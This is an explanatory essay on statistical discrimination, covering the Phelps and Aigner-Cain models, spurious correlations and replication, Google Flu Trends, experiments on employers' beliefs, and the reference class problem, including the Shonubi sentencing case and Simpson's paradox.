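# Statistical discrimination: when a group correlation is good enough to act on without knowing its cause

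## What is statistical discrimination?

Statistical discrimination means treating a person differently because of a statistical link between the person's group and some outcome. An insurer does it when it charges young drivers more because young drivers have more accidents. An employer does it when it turns down women of childbearing age because it expects many of them to take maternity leave. *Statistical Discrimination* (Lever, 2016) gives both examples, along with police who stop and search mainly young black men on the basis of group crime statistics. In all these cases the decision-maker cannot see what matters, such as a future accident, and relies on something visible that tends to accompany it.

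A group correlation is a difference between groups in how often, or how strongly, an outcome occurs. Anyone who discriminates statistically relies on such a correlation, and may know little about why it exists. Whether it is good enough to act on anyway is partly a question of evidence and partly a moral question, and the word "discrimination" tends to blur the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry distinguishes a moralized sense, in which discrimination is wrong by definition, from a neutral sense, in which it is a relative disadvantage that falls on people because of their group and may or may not be wrong. Economists who write about statistical discrimination generally use the word neutrally, to describe a reason for unequal treatment.

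The older economic theory attributed discrimination to dislike. Gary Becker's 1957 book *The Economics of Discrimination* treated prejudice as a preference like any other. The encyclopedia entry *Discrimination, Taste For* says a person has a taste for discrimination if he or she "would pay to maintain social or ..." from a group. Becker's Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992), mentions employees who turn down well-paid jobs to avoid working under a woman or a black manager. A statistical discriminator has no such aversion and would hire anyone whose expected performance justified the wage.

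An employer can also be wrong about a group. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) uses its title phrase for decisions based on false beliefs, and distinguishes them from the accurate statistical discrimination in the classic models. A hostile employer, a mistaken employer and a well-informed one may all reject the same applicant, but correct figures about the groups would give the mistaken employer a reason to change course and probably wouldn't sway the hostile one. One motive can also lead to another. *Inequality's Economic and Social Roots* (2025) describes how a group that others shut out may invest less in its skills, which then creates a statistical reason for shutting it out.

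### The model of Phelps and of Aigner and Cain

Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, began with a traveler in a strange town who has to choose between dining at the hotel and eating out. Always eating out is rational, even though the hotel would be better some evenings, if finding out about restaurants takes enough time or money and the traveler believes the hotel's is the worse choice at least half the time. Phelps thought that employers could use skin color or sex in the same way, as a stand-in for information that costs too much to collect. Phelps wrote that the theory applied to "liberal" employers with no distaste for hiring black or female workers.

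Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restated the model in a simpler form. An employer wants to know an applicant's true ability, q, but sees only a test score, y:

y = q + u

The term u is noise, meaning everything that moves the score without reflecting ability: a bad night's sleep, a lucky guess. It averages out at zero and has no connection with q. The employer also knows the applicant's group and the group's mean ability, m. The best estimate of the applicant's ability is then a weighted average of the score and the group mean:

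estimate of q = g × y + (1 − g) × m

The weight g is the share of the score's variance that is due to ability:

g = variance of q ÷ (variance of q + variance of u)

Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its mean. If scores reflected only ability, g would be 1, and if they reflected only luck, it would be 0. Test theorists call g the reliability of the test.

An applicant's group mean can help estimate ability even after a test, because the score partly reflects luck. Suppose an applicant scores 110 and belongs to a group whose mean is 100. The applicant could have an ability of 105 and five points of good luck, or an ability of 115 and five points of bad luck. The first is more likely, because 105 is closer to the mean and more people in the group have that ability. High scores therefore reflect good luck more often than bad, and a sensible estimate of the applicant's ability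 is somewhat below 110. In a group with a mean of 90, an ability of 110 is even rarer, so the same score calls for a larger correction.

Suppose two groups have means of 100 and 90, and an applicant from each scores 110. If g is 0.5, the estimate for the first applicant is 0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 100 = 105, and for the second it is 0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 90 = 100. If g is 0.9, the estimates are 109 and 108.

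| Weight on the score (g) | Estimate, group mean 100 | Estimate, group mean 90 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (score is pure noise) | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 105 | 100 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 109 | 108 | 1 |
| 1 (score is exact) | 110 | 110 | 0 |

The difference between the two applicants is always (1 − g) times the difference between the group means. Better information about the individual raises g, which shifts weight from the group mean to the individual's score. That information can be expensive. If one test gives a g of 0.5, the noise has the same variance as ability, and the employer would have to average nine independent tests of the same quality to reach 0.9. This is another form of Phelps's point about the cost of information, because the employer would have to pay for the eight extra tests but gets the group label for free.

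Even the best estimate leaves much uncertain about any one person. Suppose ability has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 15 points within each group, and g is 0.5. When two applicants, one from each group, both score 110, the one from the lower-mean group will be more able in about 37 percent of cases, although the formula always ranks that applicant second.

The formula is exact if ability and noise both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, as Aigner and Cain assume. Educational testing has long had a similar estimate, called Kelley's regressed score estimate. Brennan (2022), in *Regressed Score Estimates*, warns that its seemingly innocuous assumption of a straight-line relation between true and observed scores conflicts with some traditional results of test theory. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2025), in *Misperception and informativeness in statistical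 discrimination*, show that when employers misjudge the groups to begin with, better information can widen differences in pay, partly because employers also use it to reassign workers to different tasks.

Aigner and Cain thought that the model did not describe discrimination as economists define it. If employers pay each worker the estimated ability, each group's average pay equals its average ability, 100 in one group and 90 in the other. Yet among people whose true ability is 110, with g at 0.5, members of the first group will receive 105 on average and members of the second 100. Aigner and Cain called this inequality "profoundly disturbing" but reserved the term "economic discrimination" for groups whose average pay is out of proportion to their average productivity. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, distinguishes individual-level discrimination,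 where two people with the same score get different treatment, from group-level discrimination, where equally productive groups get different average pay.

The label can matter even when both groups have the same mean ability. If both means are 100, and the test is reliable for one group (g = 0.9) but poor for the other (g = 0.5), a score of 120 yields estimates of 118 and 110, while a score of 80 yields 82 and 90. The gains and losses cancel out over the whole range of scores, but not if the employer hires only from the top, because members of the badly measured group rarely get a high enough estimate. Aigner and Cain regarded unequal reliability as the more realistic case for black applicants in the United States, citing evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted black students' college grades less well. They also showed that employers who dislike risk would pay the badly measured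 group less on average. But they doubted that the effect was large, and concluded that statistical theories probably do not explain most discrimination in labor markets.

The model takes the means of 100 and 90 as given and doesn't explain why they differ. An employer can apply the formula without taking a view on the cause. In *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, Fang and Moro (2010) describe the source of inequality in Phelps's model as an "unexplained exogenous difference" between groups, meaning one that comes from outside the model. Phelps suggested that the employer's belief might come from past experience with the two groups, or from a general view that black people and women grow up at a disadvantage. Aigner and Cain pointed to discrimination in schooling before people look for work. Kenneth Arrow, who arrived at a statistical theory independently, worked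 out a version in which employers' own expectations produce the difference.

### Correlation, confounder, mechanism and proxy

Two things are correlated when knowing one helps to predict the other. For example, tall people tend to weigh more than short people, so knowing someone's height helps to predict their weight. But we can't tell from a correlation alone what causes what.

A confounder is a third factor that influences both of two correlated things. In a primary school, children with bigger feet read better. Age is the confounder, because older children have bigger feet and have also had more years of lessons. The correlation is real, and foot size would help someone guess which of two pupils was the better reader. It would help much less within a single class, where the children are all about the same age. A spurious correlation is an association that comes from confounding, or from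 the way someone selected or collected the data, and can fail on new cases for that reason.

A mechanism is the chain of causes by which one thing leads to another. For example, salt clears an icy path because it dissolves in the thin film of water on the ice and lowers its freezing point, so the ice melts. Someone who knows the mechanism can also predict when it will fail, such as on a night too cold for salt to melt the ice.

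A proxy is a measured feature that stands in for an unmeasured one. A used-car buyer looks at the mileage because engine wear is hard to inspect. Mileage is a decent proxy, though it makes a car driven mostly on motorways look worse than it is. In the Phelps model, the group label is a proxy for whatever the test missed about ability.

### Accuracy, new cases and fairness

People who disagree about using a group statistic are often disagreeing about different things. One is accuracy, or whether the groups differ in the outcome by as much as the figures suggest. This depends partly on what the figures count. For example, the data used to judge COMPAS, a tool for scoring the risk that a criminal defendant will offend again, record whether the police arrested a person again, not whether the person committed another crime. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues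 that this choice of outcome biases the data. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, arrest figures will overstate how much that group reoffends, however large the sample.

A correlation can be accurate for the people in the records and still fail for the people someone now has to decide about. Shoe size predicts reading ability across a whole school but hardly at all within one class. Likewise, an employer's figures on past recruits may be accurate but describe applicants who went to school twenty years ago.

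Accurate statistics do not settle whether a practice is fair. The employer who avoids women of childbearing age may have accurate figures on maternity leave. But the feminist objection, as Lever presents it, is that employers are able to penalize women for their fertility, and better statistics would not answer that. Lever reports the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's view that there is nothing obviously wrong with relying on statistics when finer evidence is unavailable or too hard to get, and that any wrong lies in some other feature of the treatment. *Differences That Make a Difference* similarly locates the wrong in the unreasonable burdens that a practice imposes on people. Lever is less sure that relying on statistics is harmless, and asks why statistics should justify inequalities that custom or religion used to justify.

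Some critics distrust the theory itself. According to Quartz, the economist William Spriggs saw the concept as an example of how racism enters modern economics. Onuchic cites Tilcsik's argument that the theory can lead people to see stereotyping as useful and acceptable. Phelps did not offer the theory as an excuse, and wrote, "Discrimination is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical."

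### Degrees of understanding

Someone who finds a correlation may know a lot, a little or nothing about why it holds. Suppose a lender notices that people who apply for loans after midnight default more often than people who apply during the day. If the lender has only last year's loans, this is a bare correlation. It may be a chance correlation, especially if the lender looked through several hundred variables before finding it. If the pattern appears again in loans that weren't used to find it, from the following year or from another lender, it is a replicated correlation. Chance is then a much less likely explanation, but the lender still doesn't know why the hour is related to repayment.

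A plausible explanation is a reasonable but untested story of why the correlation holds. US insurance regulators and actuaries call this a "rational explanation". For example, people who apply for loans in the middle of the night may need money urgently. A causal account explains the correlation by a mechanism that someone has tested, either by intervening or by measuring the intermediate steps. The lender might check account balances and find that the night applicants were short of cash, and that among people with equal balances, the hour they applied made no difference to defaults.

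These degrees are not strictly ordered, since a plausible explanation can come before any replication. The lender could have thought of the urgent-need explanation on the day the pattern first appeared. If the night applicants had defaulted less often, an explanation about hard-working people on late shifts would have come to mind just as easily.

The Phelps formula gives the same estimates however well the gap between groups is understood. An employer who enters group means of 100 and 90 gets estimates of 105 and 100, whether the ten-point gap is an accident of one year's records or the well-studied result of unequal schools. But only an employer who knows that the schools caused the gap has a reason to stop using the mean of 90 when the schools improve.

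## How can we tell that a group correlation is real?

A lender who searches several hundred variables for signs of default will find some that seem to predict it, even if none of them has anything to do with default. To test a correlation, an analyst calculates the p-value, which is the probability that luck alone would produce a correlation at least as strong as the one in the data. If the p-value is below a chosen level, usually 0.05, the analyst calls the correlation statistically significant. At that level, about 5 percent of unrelated variables will pass the test. Someone who runs independent tests on 20 unrelated variables has a 64 percent chance of at least one significant result, and someone who tests 1,000 should expect about 50.

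Tests also miss real links. The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a link that exists. This probability is higher when the link is stronger or there are more records.

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, combined these quantities in a formula for the share of significant findings that are true:

share true = (power × R) ÷ (power × R + α)

Here α is the significance level, and R is the ratio of real links to false ones among everything the analyst tests. Suppose the lender tests 1,000 inputs, of which 10 are truly linked to default, so R is 10/990. With a power of 0.8, the lender will find 8 of the 10. At a significance level of 0.05, about 50 of the other 990 will also pass. Only 8 of the roughly 58 inputs that pass, or 14 percent, are truly linked to default.

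The lender can then retest the hits on loans it didn't use in the search. A real link has an 80 percent chance of passing again, compared with 5 percent for a false one, so the retest should remove most of the false links and keep most of the real ones.

| Stage | Real links left | False links left | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| After the search | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
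| After one retest | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| After a second retest | 5.1 | 0.1 | 98% |

But the lender has now lost about half of the real links. The other common remedy is a stricter significance level. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.00005 and reduces the expected number of false hits to 0.05. But with the same records, the power would drop to roughly 0.1, and the lender would find one real link instead of eight. Restoring the power to 0.8 would take about three times as many records, which is no more data than the search and two retests use together, and would keep eight of the ten links rather than five. Separate retests have the advantage that the lender can run them on another year or region.

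Retesting a link helps only if people also count the tests that fail to find it. Suppose ten lenders each run the search, and everyone hears about any link that at least one of them finds. Nearly all ten real links will turn up, but so will about 400 false ones, so only about 2.5 percent of the reported links will be real. Ioannidis makes the same point about popular research fields, where many teams look for the same thing and only the successes attract attention.

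Genetics had this problem on a large scale. Ioannidis imagines a search through 100,000 gene variants, of which about ten affect the risk of schizophrenia. Even with a power of 0.6, a variant that just reaches significance has only about 12 chances in 10,000 of being one of the ten. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied at least three times had replicated consistently.

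Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, dispute Ioannidis's general conclusion about published research. They agree that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but find "a degree of circularity" in the proof, because the model allows even very good studies to provide only modest evidence. In the formula, a result that barely reaches 0.05 counts for as much as one that luck would produce once in a billion tries. This matters for large insurers and lenders because, with millions of records, a substantial gap between two groups can be far too large for chance to be a serious explanation.

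*Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* explains that the model also treats every hypothesis as either true or false. But two groups probably differ at least slightly in almost everything. With enough records, an employer could establish beyond doubt that one group scores a tenth of a point higher than another, but a difference that small would be useless in hiring.

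### How a mechanism can stand in for a retest

A significant result is more likely to reflect a real link if the link was likely before the test. Suppose the lender tests only one input, how much money borrowers have left at the end of the month, and therefore has good reason to put the chance of a real link at one half. One significant result then raises that chance to 94 percent.

The two cases are easier to compare as odds. Each significant result multiplies the odds that a link is real by the test's power divided by its significance level, which is 0.8 ÷ 0.05 = 16. An input from the big search starts at odds of 1 to 99 and needs three significant results in a row to reach a 98 percent probability of being real. Knowing a mechanism well enough to start at even odds multiplies the odds by 99 before any test, which is more than one significant retest would (16) and less than two would (256).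 Retests and knowledge of the mechanism can therefore partly replace each other, so someone with little idea why a correlation holds needs more retests.

The even odds have to come from something other than the correlation itself. Suppose that after the search, the lender asks a colleague to explain each link it found. If the colleague can think of an explanation for nine in ten of the real links and six in ten of the false ones, keeping only the explained links raises the share that are real from 14 to about 20 percent. To help as much as a retest, the colleague would have to fail to explain almost all of the false links, but most people can invent explanations for more of them than that.

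Ioannidis also allows for bias, meaning flaws in design, analysis or reporting that produce findings where there should be none. If bias makes one in ten results positive that would otherwise have been negative, the lender's 14 percent falls to about 5 percent. With even prior odds, the figure falls only from 94 to 85 percent.

### Is a very large database enough?

Anderson (2008), then the editor of *Wired*, argued in *The End of Theory* that big data had made this kind of caution obsolete. He knew the standard objection that a correlation may be a coincidence, but thought that companies with enough data could stop looking for models and say, "Correlation is enough." His main example was Google, which ranked web pages and matched advertisements to them without any theory of why one page was better than another.

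Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in the same year, was a good test of the idea. It used searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. Its engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and looked for the best matches. In a search of that size, coincidences with odds of one in a million should turn up about 50 times, and the model used only 45 terms. The engineers knew that some matches were meaningless, and they removed searches about high school basketball by hand because the basketball season happens to coincide with the flu season.

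In 2009 a flu pandemic began outside the usual season, and Google Flu Trends missed it completely. Google revised the model, but between August 2011 and September 2013 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and at one point more than double the CDC's. The later errors probably had a different cause. Google kept changing its search engine, for example by suggesting further searches to users, which changed the link between searching and illness (a distribution shift).

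A simple projection from the CDC's reports, which were a couple of weeks old, had about a third less error than Google's flu estimates. Combining the two sources cut the error to less than half of Google's. This was also less error than the CDC reports gave alone, so the searches did contain information about flu. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), who had analyzed the failure of Google's estimates, stressed that such problems are not inherent in big data.

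Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, replied to Anderson with mathematics. They start from theorems about unavoidable patterns. Any string of nine digits, each of them 0 or 1, has the same digit in three evenly spaced positions. The string 011001100, for example, has a 0 in positions 1, 5 and 9. A string of eight digits can avoid this, as 01100110 does. Van der Waerden's theorem extends the result to evenly spaced runs of any length and to any number of different digits, provided the string is long enough. Ramsey's theorem gives a similar result for relationships. In any group of six people, either three all know each other or three are all strangers.

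A database can be written as a long string of digits, so a large enough one must contain such patterns, even if it was filled by tossing coins. Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, which makes it a chance correlation in the sense used here. They also show that almost all long strings are random, meaning that no program could compress them much, and conclude that most correlations in very large databases are spurious.

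The theorems are correct, but I think that conclusion goes beyond what they prove. Almost all *possible* databases are random, but a lender's loan records aren't a random draw from all possible databases. The unavoidable patterns are also small. A string of 0s and 1s must be 1,132 digits long before it is certain to contain six evenly spaced digits that are the same. For a correlation that someone chose in advance, more records are better. Two unrelated variables will typically show a chance correlation of about 0.1 among 100 people, and about 0.01 among 10,000. A larger database does harm when people also search through more patterns, as with the 50 million search terms. Pawliuk and Waddell (2019), in *Using Ramsey Theory to Measure Unavoidable Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, have since tried to quantify the problem.

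Calude and Longo also warn against relying on the past to repeat itself, because a system with many parts may take extremely long to return to an earlier state. If 100 numbered balls start in one of two urns, and each second a randomly chosen ball switches urns, all the balls will be back in the first urn after about 2¹⁰⁰ seconds on average, which is trillions of times the age of the universe. This is a problem for anyone who waits for an exact precedent, but an insurer only needs the accident rate of a large group to stay about the same from one year to the next.

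Calude and Longo object only to using data mining in place of theory. Anderson's examples are also more favorable to relying on correlations than most. Google finds out within hours whether people click on an advertisement, so it constantly retests its correlations, and a mistake does little harm. An employer may wait years to find out how good a recruit is, and usually never learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

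### How accurate are people's beliefs about groups?

Many people who discriminate statistically rely on untested impressions of a group. Economists long paid little attention to whether such impressions are right. Onuchic notes that most models of discrimination assume that employers' beliefs are correct. Bohren and colleagues reviewed the papers on discrimination published in ten journals between 1990 and 2018. About 62 percent distinguished dislike from statistical discrimination, but fewer than 7 percent allowed for false beliefs in the analysis.

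Bohren and colleagues also ran an experiment. They recruited 589 people online, in the United States and India, to act as workers and answer 50 multiple-choice math questions. Another 577 people acted as employers. Each employer saw 20 worker profiles and named the highest wage they would pay each worker. The profiles gave the worker's age, gender, country and details such as a favorite movie, but not the test score. Employers earned a cent for every correct answer by a worker they hired. Afterward, they guessed each group's average score.

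| Comparison | True gap in score | Believed gap | Gap in wage offers (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men minus women | 3.32 | 1.89 | 1.05 |
| US minus India | 0.65 | −2.72 | −2.14 |
| Under 33 minus over 33 | 0.37 | 1.84 | 0.54 |

The employers were wrong about all three. They underestimated the gap between men and women, overestimated the gap between younger and older workers about fivefold, and thought that Indians did much better than Americans when the two groups did about equally well. Half of the employers could earn extra money for accurate guesses, but their guesses were no different from the others'. The false belief about Indians and Americans is more than enough to explain why employers offered Americans lower wages. A researcher who saw only the wages and the true scores, and assumed that employers knew the scores, would have concluded that they were prejudiced against Americans.

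Bohren and colleagues then told the employers the true averages and showed them ten more profiles. The gap in offers between Indians and Americans fell by about half. The gap between men and women grew from about 1.1 to 1.7 cents, because the employers had underestimated the difference between their averages. Correcting a false belief can therefore hurt the group with the lower average. The sums were small and the employers inexperienced, so the size of their errors is probably a poor guide to how wrong an insurer with decades of claims records would be.

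The experiment also produced what looks like a chance correlation. The profiles said whether a worker preferred tea or coffee, which Bohren and colleagues included as something that shouldn't matter. Tea drinkers scored 0.4 points higher, with a p-value of 0.02. But the test counted every viewing of a profile as a separate observation, giving 11,540 observations of only 589 workers. Among 589 people, a gap of 0.4 points could easily arise by chance.

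Bohren and colleagues point to a model of such errors that Bordalo, Coffman, Gennaioli and Shleifer published in 2016 in *Stereotypes*. In the model, people think of a trait as typical of a group if it is more common there than in other groups, even if it is rare in all of them. Suppose 2 percent of the tenants in one group fall behind on the rent, and 1 percent in another. Because falling behind is twice as common in the first group, a landlord associates that group with late rent and may guess that 10 percent of its tenants fall behind. The stereotype is based on a real difference but exaggerates it.

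In the Phelps model, an employer who believes the gap between two groups is twice its real size will deduct twice as much from the estimate for a member of the lower group. In the experiment, however, exaggeration fits the beliefs about age but not those about gender or nationality.

Other evidence shows that people's errors vary by group. Escudé and colleagues cite studies in which users of the question-and-answer site StackExchange held false beliefs about women's abilities, and employers and bail judges held false beliefs about racial differences in crime. In *Picturing Perceptions* (2026), participants greatly underestimated what Asian Americans earn, but white women judged their own group's earnings almost perfectly. So people can be accurate, at least about a group they know well.

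Even that isn't reliable. According to *Interplay between social contact and media exposure* (2026), Americans, including members of minorities, tend to overestimate the size of minority populations. A mistake about a group's size can lead to a mistake about its behavior. If a group makes up 10 percent of drivers and has 20 percent of the accidents, its members have accidents at twice the average rate. Someone who thinks the group makes up 20 percent of drivers would conclude that their rate is average.

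### What replication cannot show

Records can correct a false impression, and retests can rule out luck, but neither helps if every sample has the same flaw. Ioannidis imagines a tumor that has nothing to do with diet. In his example, researchers have studied 60 nutrients and linked all of them to the tumor, reporting that the third of people who eat the most of a nutrient have 1.2 to 1.4 times the risk of the third who eat the least. The findings agree closely, but they measure only the studies' shared bias.

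The way someone selects the cases can have the same effect. Suppose half of a firm's applicants do well on an entrance test, half have a referral from a current employee, and the two are unrelated. The firm hires everyone who has at least one. Out of 400 applicants, it will hire 100 with both, 100 with only a good test result and 100 with only a referral. Every employee without a referral did well on the test, but only half of those with a referral did. If the test measures ability, the firm's records will show that referred employees are less able on average. The same correlation will appear every year and in every branch that hires this way, and more records will only make the estimate more precise.

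The correlation is accurate for the firm's staff, but a manager would be wrong to hold referrals against applicants, because referred and non-referred applicants are equally able. The correlation is spurious, and retesting it on staff records would never reveal that.

Google's engineers would have had the same problem with searches for high school basketball. These searches and flu cases both rise in winter, so each new winter would have seemed to confirm that people search for basketball when they have the flu. Only an outbreak at another time of year could have shown otherwise. Likewise, another ten years of arrest records will repeat any bias in whom the police arrest.

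A more useful retest uses data without the suspected flaw. For arrest records, that could be a confidential survey asking people in both groups what offenses they have committed. People may lie or forget, but there is no particular reason to expect those errors to produce the same gap as biased policing. The retest is easier for the firm, which only has to look up the test results of the applicants it turned down.

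## Which group should a person be judged by?

In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the English logician John Venn asked how likely a man called John Smith was to live to 61. Smith was English, 50 years old and had tuberculosis. Englishmen of 50 and people with tuberculosis die at different rates, and Smith belongs to any number of other groups as well. The rates for all these groups can be correct, so someone can confirm that a group correlation is real and still not know whether to apply it to Smith. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later called this the reference class problem. A reference class is the group whose frequency someone uses to estimate a probability for one person.

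Franklin (2011), in *The Objective Bayesian Conceptualisation of Proof and Reference Class Problems*, discusses Tex, a Texan philosopher. Suppose 90 percent of Texans are rich and 10 percent of philosophers are. Both figures could be correct whether all Texan philosophers were rich or none were, as long as fewer than one in ten philosophers live in Texas. More precise versions of the two figures wouldn't show how likely Tex is to be rich. To find that out, someone would have to count how many Texan philosophers are rich.

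A person belongs to many groups, and each can give a different estimate of their risk. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, imagines an algorithm that gives a risk score of 8 to Emily, a 20-year-old white woman. The share of people with an 8 who go on to have the predicted outcome depends on whether we count all of them or only, for example, the women or the 20-year-olds.

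| People with a score of 8 | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women | 65% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

The estimate falls and then rises again as the group gets narrower, so there is no reason to think it would stay at 70 percent if we learned another detail about Emily. Hu uses the example to dispute a common claim about fairness, that a score calibrated within groups means the same thing for everyone who gets it. A score is calibrated within groups if, among the people in each group who get it, the share who have the outcome matches the score. The score in the example is calibrated by race and by age, but an 8 goes with a 92.5 percent risk among men and 67.5 percent among women. Only an algorithm that never made mistakes could be calibrated within every group, because anyone could form a group from the people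 it got wrong.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem of choosing a group arises whether probability is defined as a frequency, a tendency, the support that evidence gives to a conclusion, or a reasonable degree of belief. Under each definition, we have to decide which facts about a person to take into account. In Hájek's view, the definitions that avoid the problem put so few limits on belief that they are little use in making decisions. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) similarly argues that treating probabilities as degrees of belief doesn't solve the problem. Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional. A Texan philosopher then has one probability of being rich given that he is a Texan and another given that he is a philosopher, and they don't contradict each other. But Hájek accepts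 that this doesn't tell us which one to act on.

### The toll collector and the 117 couriers

In December 1991, customs officers at JFK Airport arrested Charles Shonubi, who had swallowed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. Shonubi had made seven earlier trips, and federal guidelines tied the sentence to the total quantity. The range for the last trip alone was 78 to 97 months. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, multiplied 427.4 grams by the eight trips and imposed a sentence of 151 months.

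An appeals court rejected the multiplication, so Weinstein turned to the records of 117 other Nigerians whom officers had caught at JFK with swallowed heroin in the same period. They had carried an average of 432.1 grams. Weinstein concluded that Shonubi had carried between 1,000 and 3,000 grams in all, and again imposed a sentence of 151 months. *United States v. Shonubi* (Newman, 1997) overturned that sentence too, because the records showed only what other people had done.

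Colyvan, Regan and Ferson praised this decision in *Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?* (2001), partly because the right class is so hard to establish. Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and Franklin asks why the court should compare him with drug couriers rather than other toll collectors. Tillers (2004), in *Are You Burdened by Your Reference Classes?*, points out that the statistics affected only the punishment, since a jury had already found Shonubi guilty of smuggling. Tillers also doubts that anyone can draw conclusions about people without sometimes burdening them for the groups they belong to.

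The 117 couriers had more plausible alternatives than toll collectors, whom nobody seriously considers the right class. One of the court's experts packed a pound of powdered sugar into 103 balloons, thought about swallowing them, and concluded that couriers learn with practice. If so, Shonubi's first trip should be compared with other couriers' first trips. The 117 had also all been caught, and if heavier loads are easier to detect, their average overstates how much couriers carried on undetected trips.

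### Screening off

Sometimes one fact makes another irrelevant. Suppose 10 percent of high-mileage drivers make an insurance claim each year, compared with 5 percent of low-mileage drivers. In group A, 80 percent of drivers have high mileage, and in group B, 20 percent do.

| | High mileage | Low mileage | All drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 of 800 (10%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 90 of 1,000 (9%) |
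| Group B | 20 of 200 (10%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |

Group A has half as many claims again as group B, but the groups don't differ at all within a mileage band. Mileage screens off the group label, which means that the label predicts nothing more once the mileage is known:

P(claim | mileage and group) = P(claim | mileage)

If an average claim costs $10,000, an insurer that knows only a driver's group would have to charge $900 in group A and $600 in group B to break even. An insurer that knows the driver's mileage would charge $1,000 or $500. Pricing by group still reduces the average error to $160, from $250 when everyone is charged $750. But only drivers who are typical of their group get a more accurate price. A low-mileage driver in group A should pay $500, but pricing by group raises that driver's price from $750 to $900.

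Screening off depends on good measurement. Suppose the insurer asks drivers for their mileage, and one in five reports the wrong band. Half of the drivers in group A who report a low mileage actually have a high one, so 7.5 percent of those who report a low mileage will claim. In group B, about 5.3 percent of those who report a low mileage will claim. The group label is informative again, for the same reason that an employer in the Phelps model uses the group mean when a test is noisy. An insurer that records mileage with a device in the car has much less use for the label.

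### When the subgroups point the other way

A group difference can also reverse within subgroups, which is called Simpson's paradox. Weinberger (2023), in *The Insufficiency of Statistics for Detecting Racial Discrimination by Police*, gives the example of early COVID-19 cases. Italy's patients were older than China's, so a larger share of them died overall, even though the share was larger in China within every age group.

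Suppose an insurer compares drivers who took an advanced driving course with drivers who did not.

| | High mileage | Low mileage | All drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the course | 80 of 800 (10%) | 8 of 200 (4%) | 88 of 1,000 (8.8%) |
| Did not | 24 of 200 (12%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 64 of 1,000 (6.4%) |

Overall, drivers who took the course claim more than those who didn't, but they claim less within both the high-mileage and low-mileage groups. Should the insurer pay for everyone to take the course?

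Perhaps people who already drove a lot were more likely to sign up. Mileage is then a confounder, and the insurer should compare drivers within each band. Half of all the drivers have a high mileage, so if everyone took the course, the claim rate would be

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 4% = 7%

If no one took it, the rate would be 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 5% = 8.5%. The course prevents accidents.

But the course may make people more confident, so they drive more. The extra mileage is then an effect of the course, and comparing people with equal mileage would hide it. The insurer should look at the last column instead. If everyone took the course, the claim rate would rise from 7.6 percent to 8.8 percent.

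The records are the same in both cases. As Weinberger explains, any data that could come from one of these causal arrangements could also come from the other, so the insurer can't learn which it faces by collecting more data of this kind. It would need evidence about causes, for example from checking how much people drove before the course or from offering the course to randomly chosen drivers.

An insurer that only wants to set prices for these drivers doesn't need to answer the causal question. If it knows both facts about a driver, it can use the four rates in the middle of the table. If it knows only who took the course, it should charge those drivers more, even if the course made them safer. The insurer does have to answer the causal question if it wants to change something, and so does anyone who wants to know what causes a group difference.

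Weinberger is mainly concerned with the second kind of question. He discusses an imaginary population, taken from Neil and Winship, of 100,000 black and 100,000 white residents. The police stop 10,000 of the black residents and 5,000 of the white ones, so the number of stops per resident is twice as high for black residents. There are 15,000 black and 10,000 white offenders, so the number of stops per offender is 1.33 times as high for black residents. If the police stop people only in public spaces, and 40,000 black and 20,000 white residents use those spaces, the police stop a quarter of the people in each group who use them.

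Weinberger argues that whether the last comparison clears the police depends on why more black residents use public spaces. If race affected where families could get a mortgage, and so whether they live in neighborhoods where people spend more time outdoors, then race affects who is stopped by affecting who uses public spaces. Someone who thinks that the choice to patrol those spaces is itself discriminatory should then use the first ratio. Weinberger concludes that such ratios are evidence for or against discrimination only when combined with assumptions about causes. Those assumptions still don't settle which police criteria are legitimate.

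### How much would one more fact change?

The chemist in the Shonubi case weighed the heroin in only four balloons and multiplied the average by 103. The defense didn't object. The balloons presumably came from one batch, so there was little reason to expect the other 99 to be different. The philosopher Wesley Salmon called a reference class homogeneous if no further relevant fact would divide it into parts with different frequencies. Dividing high-mileage drivers into groups A and B wouldn't produce different frequencies, but dividing them by how often they drive at night probably would.

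Salmon describes the right class, but a decision-maker can rarely be sure of having found it. If accidents depend entirely on the details of speed, attention and traffic, a class is fully homogeneous only if everyone in it has an accident or no one does.

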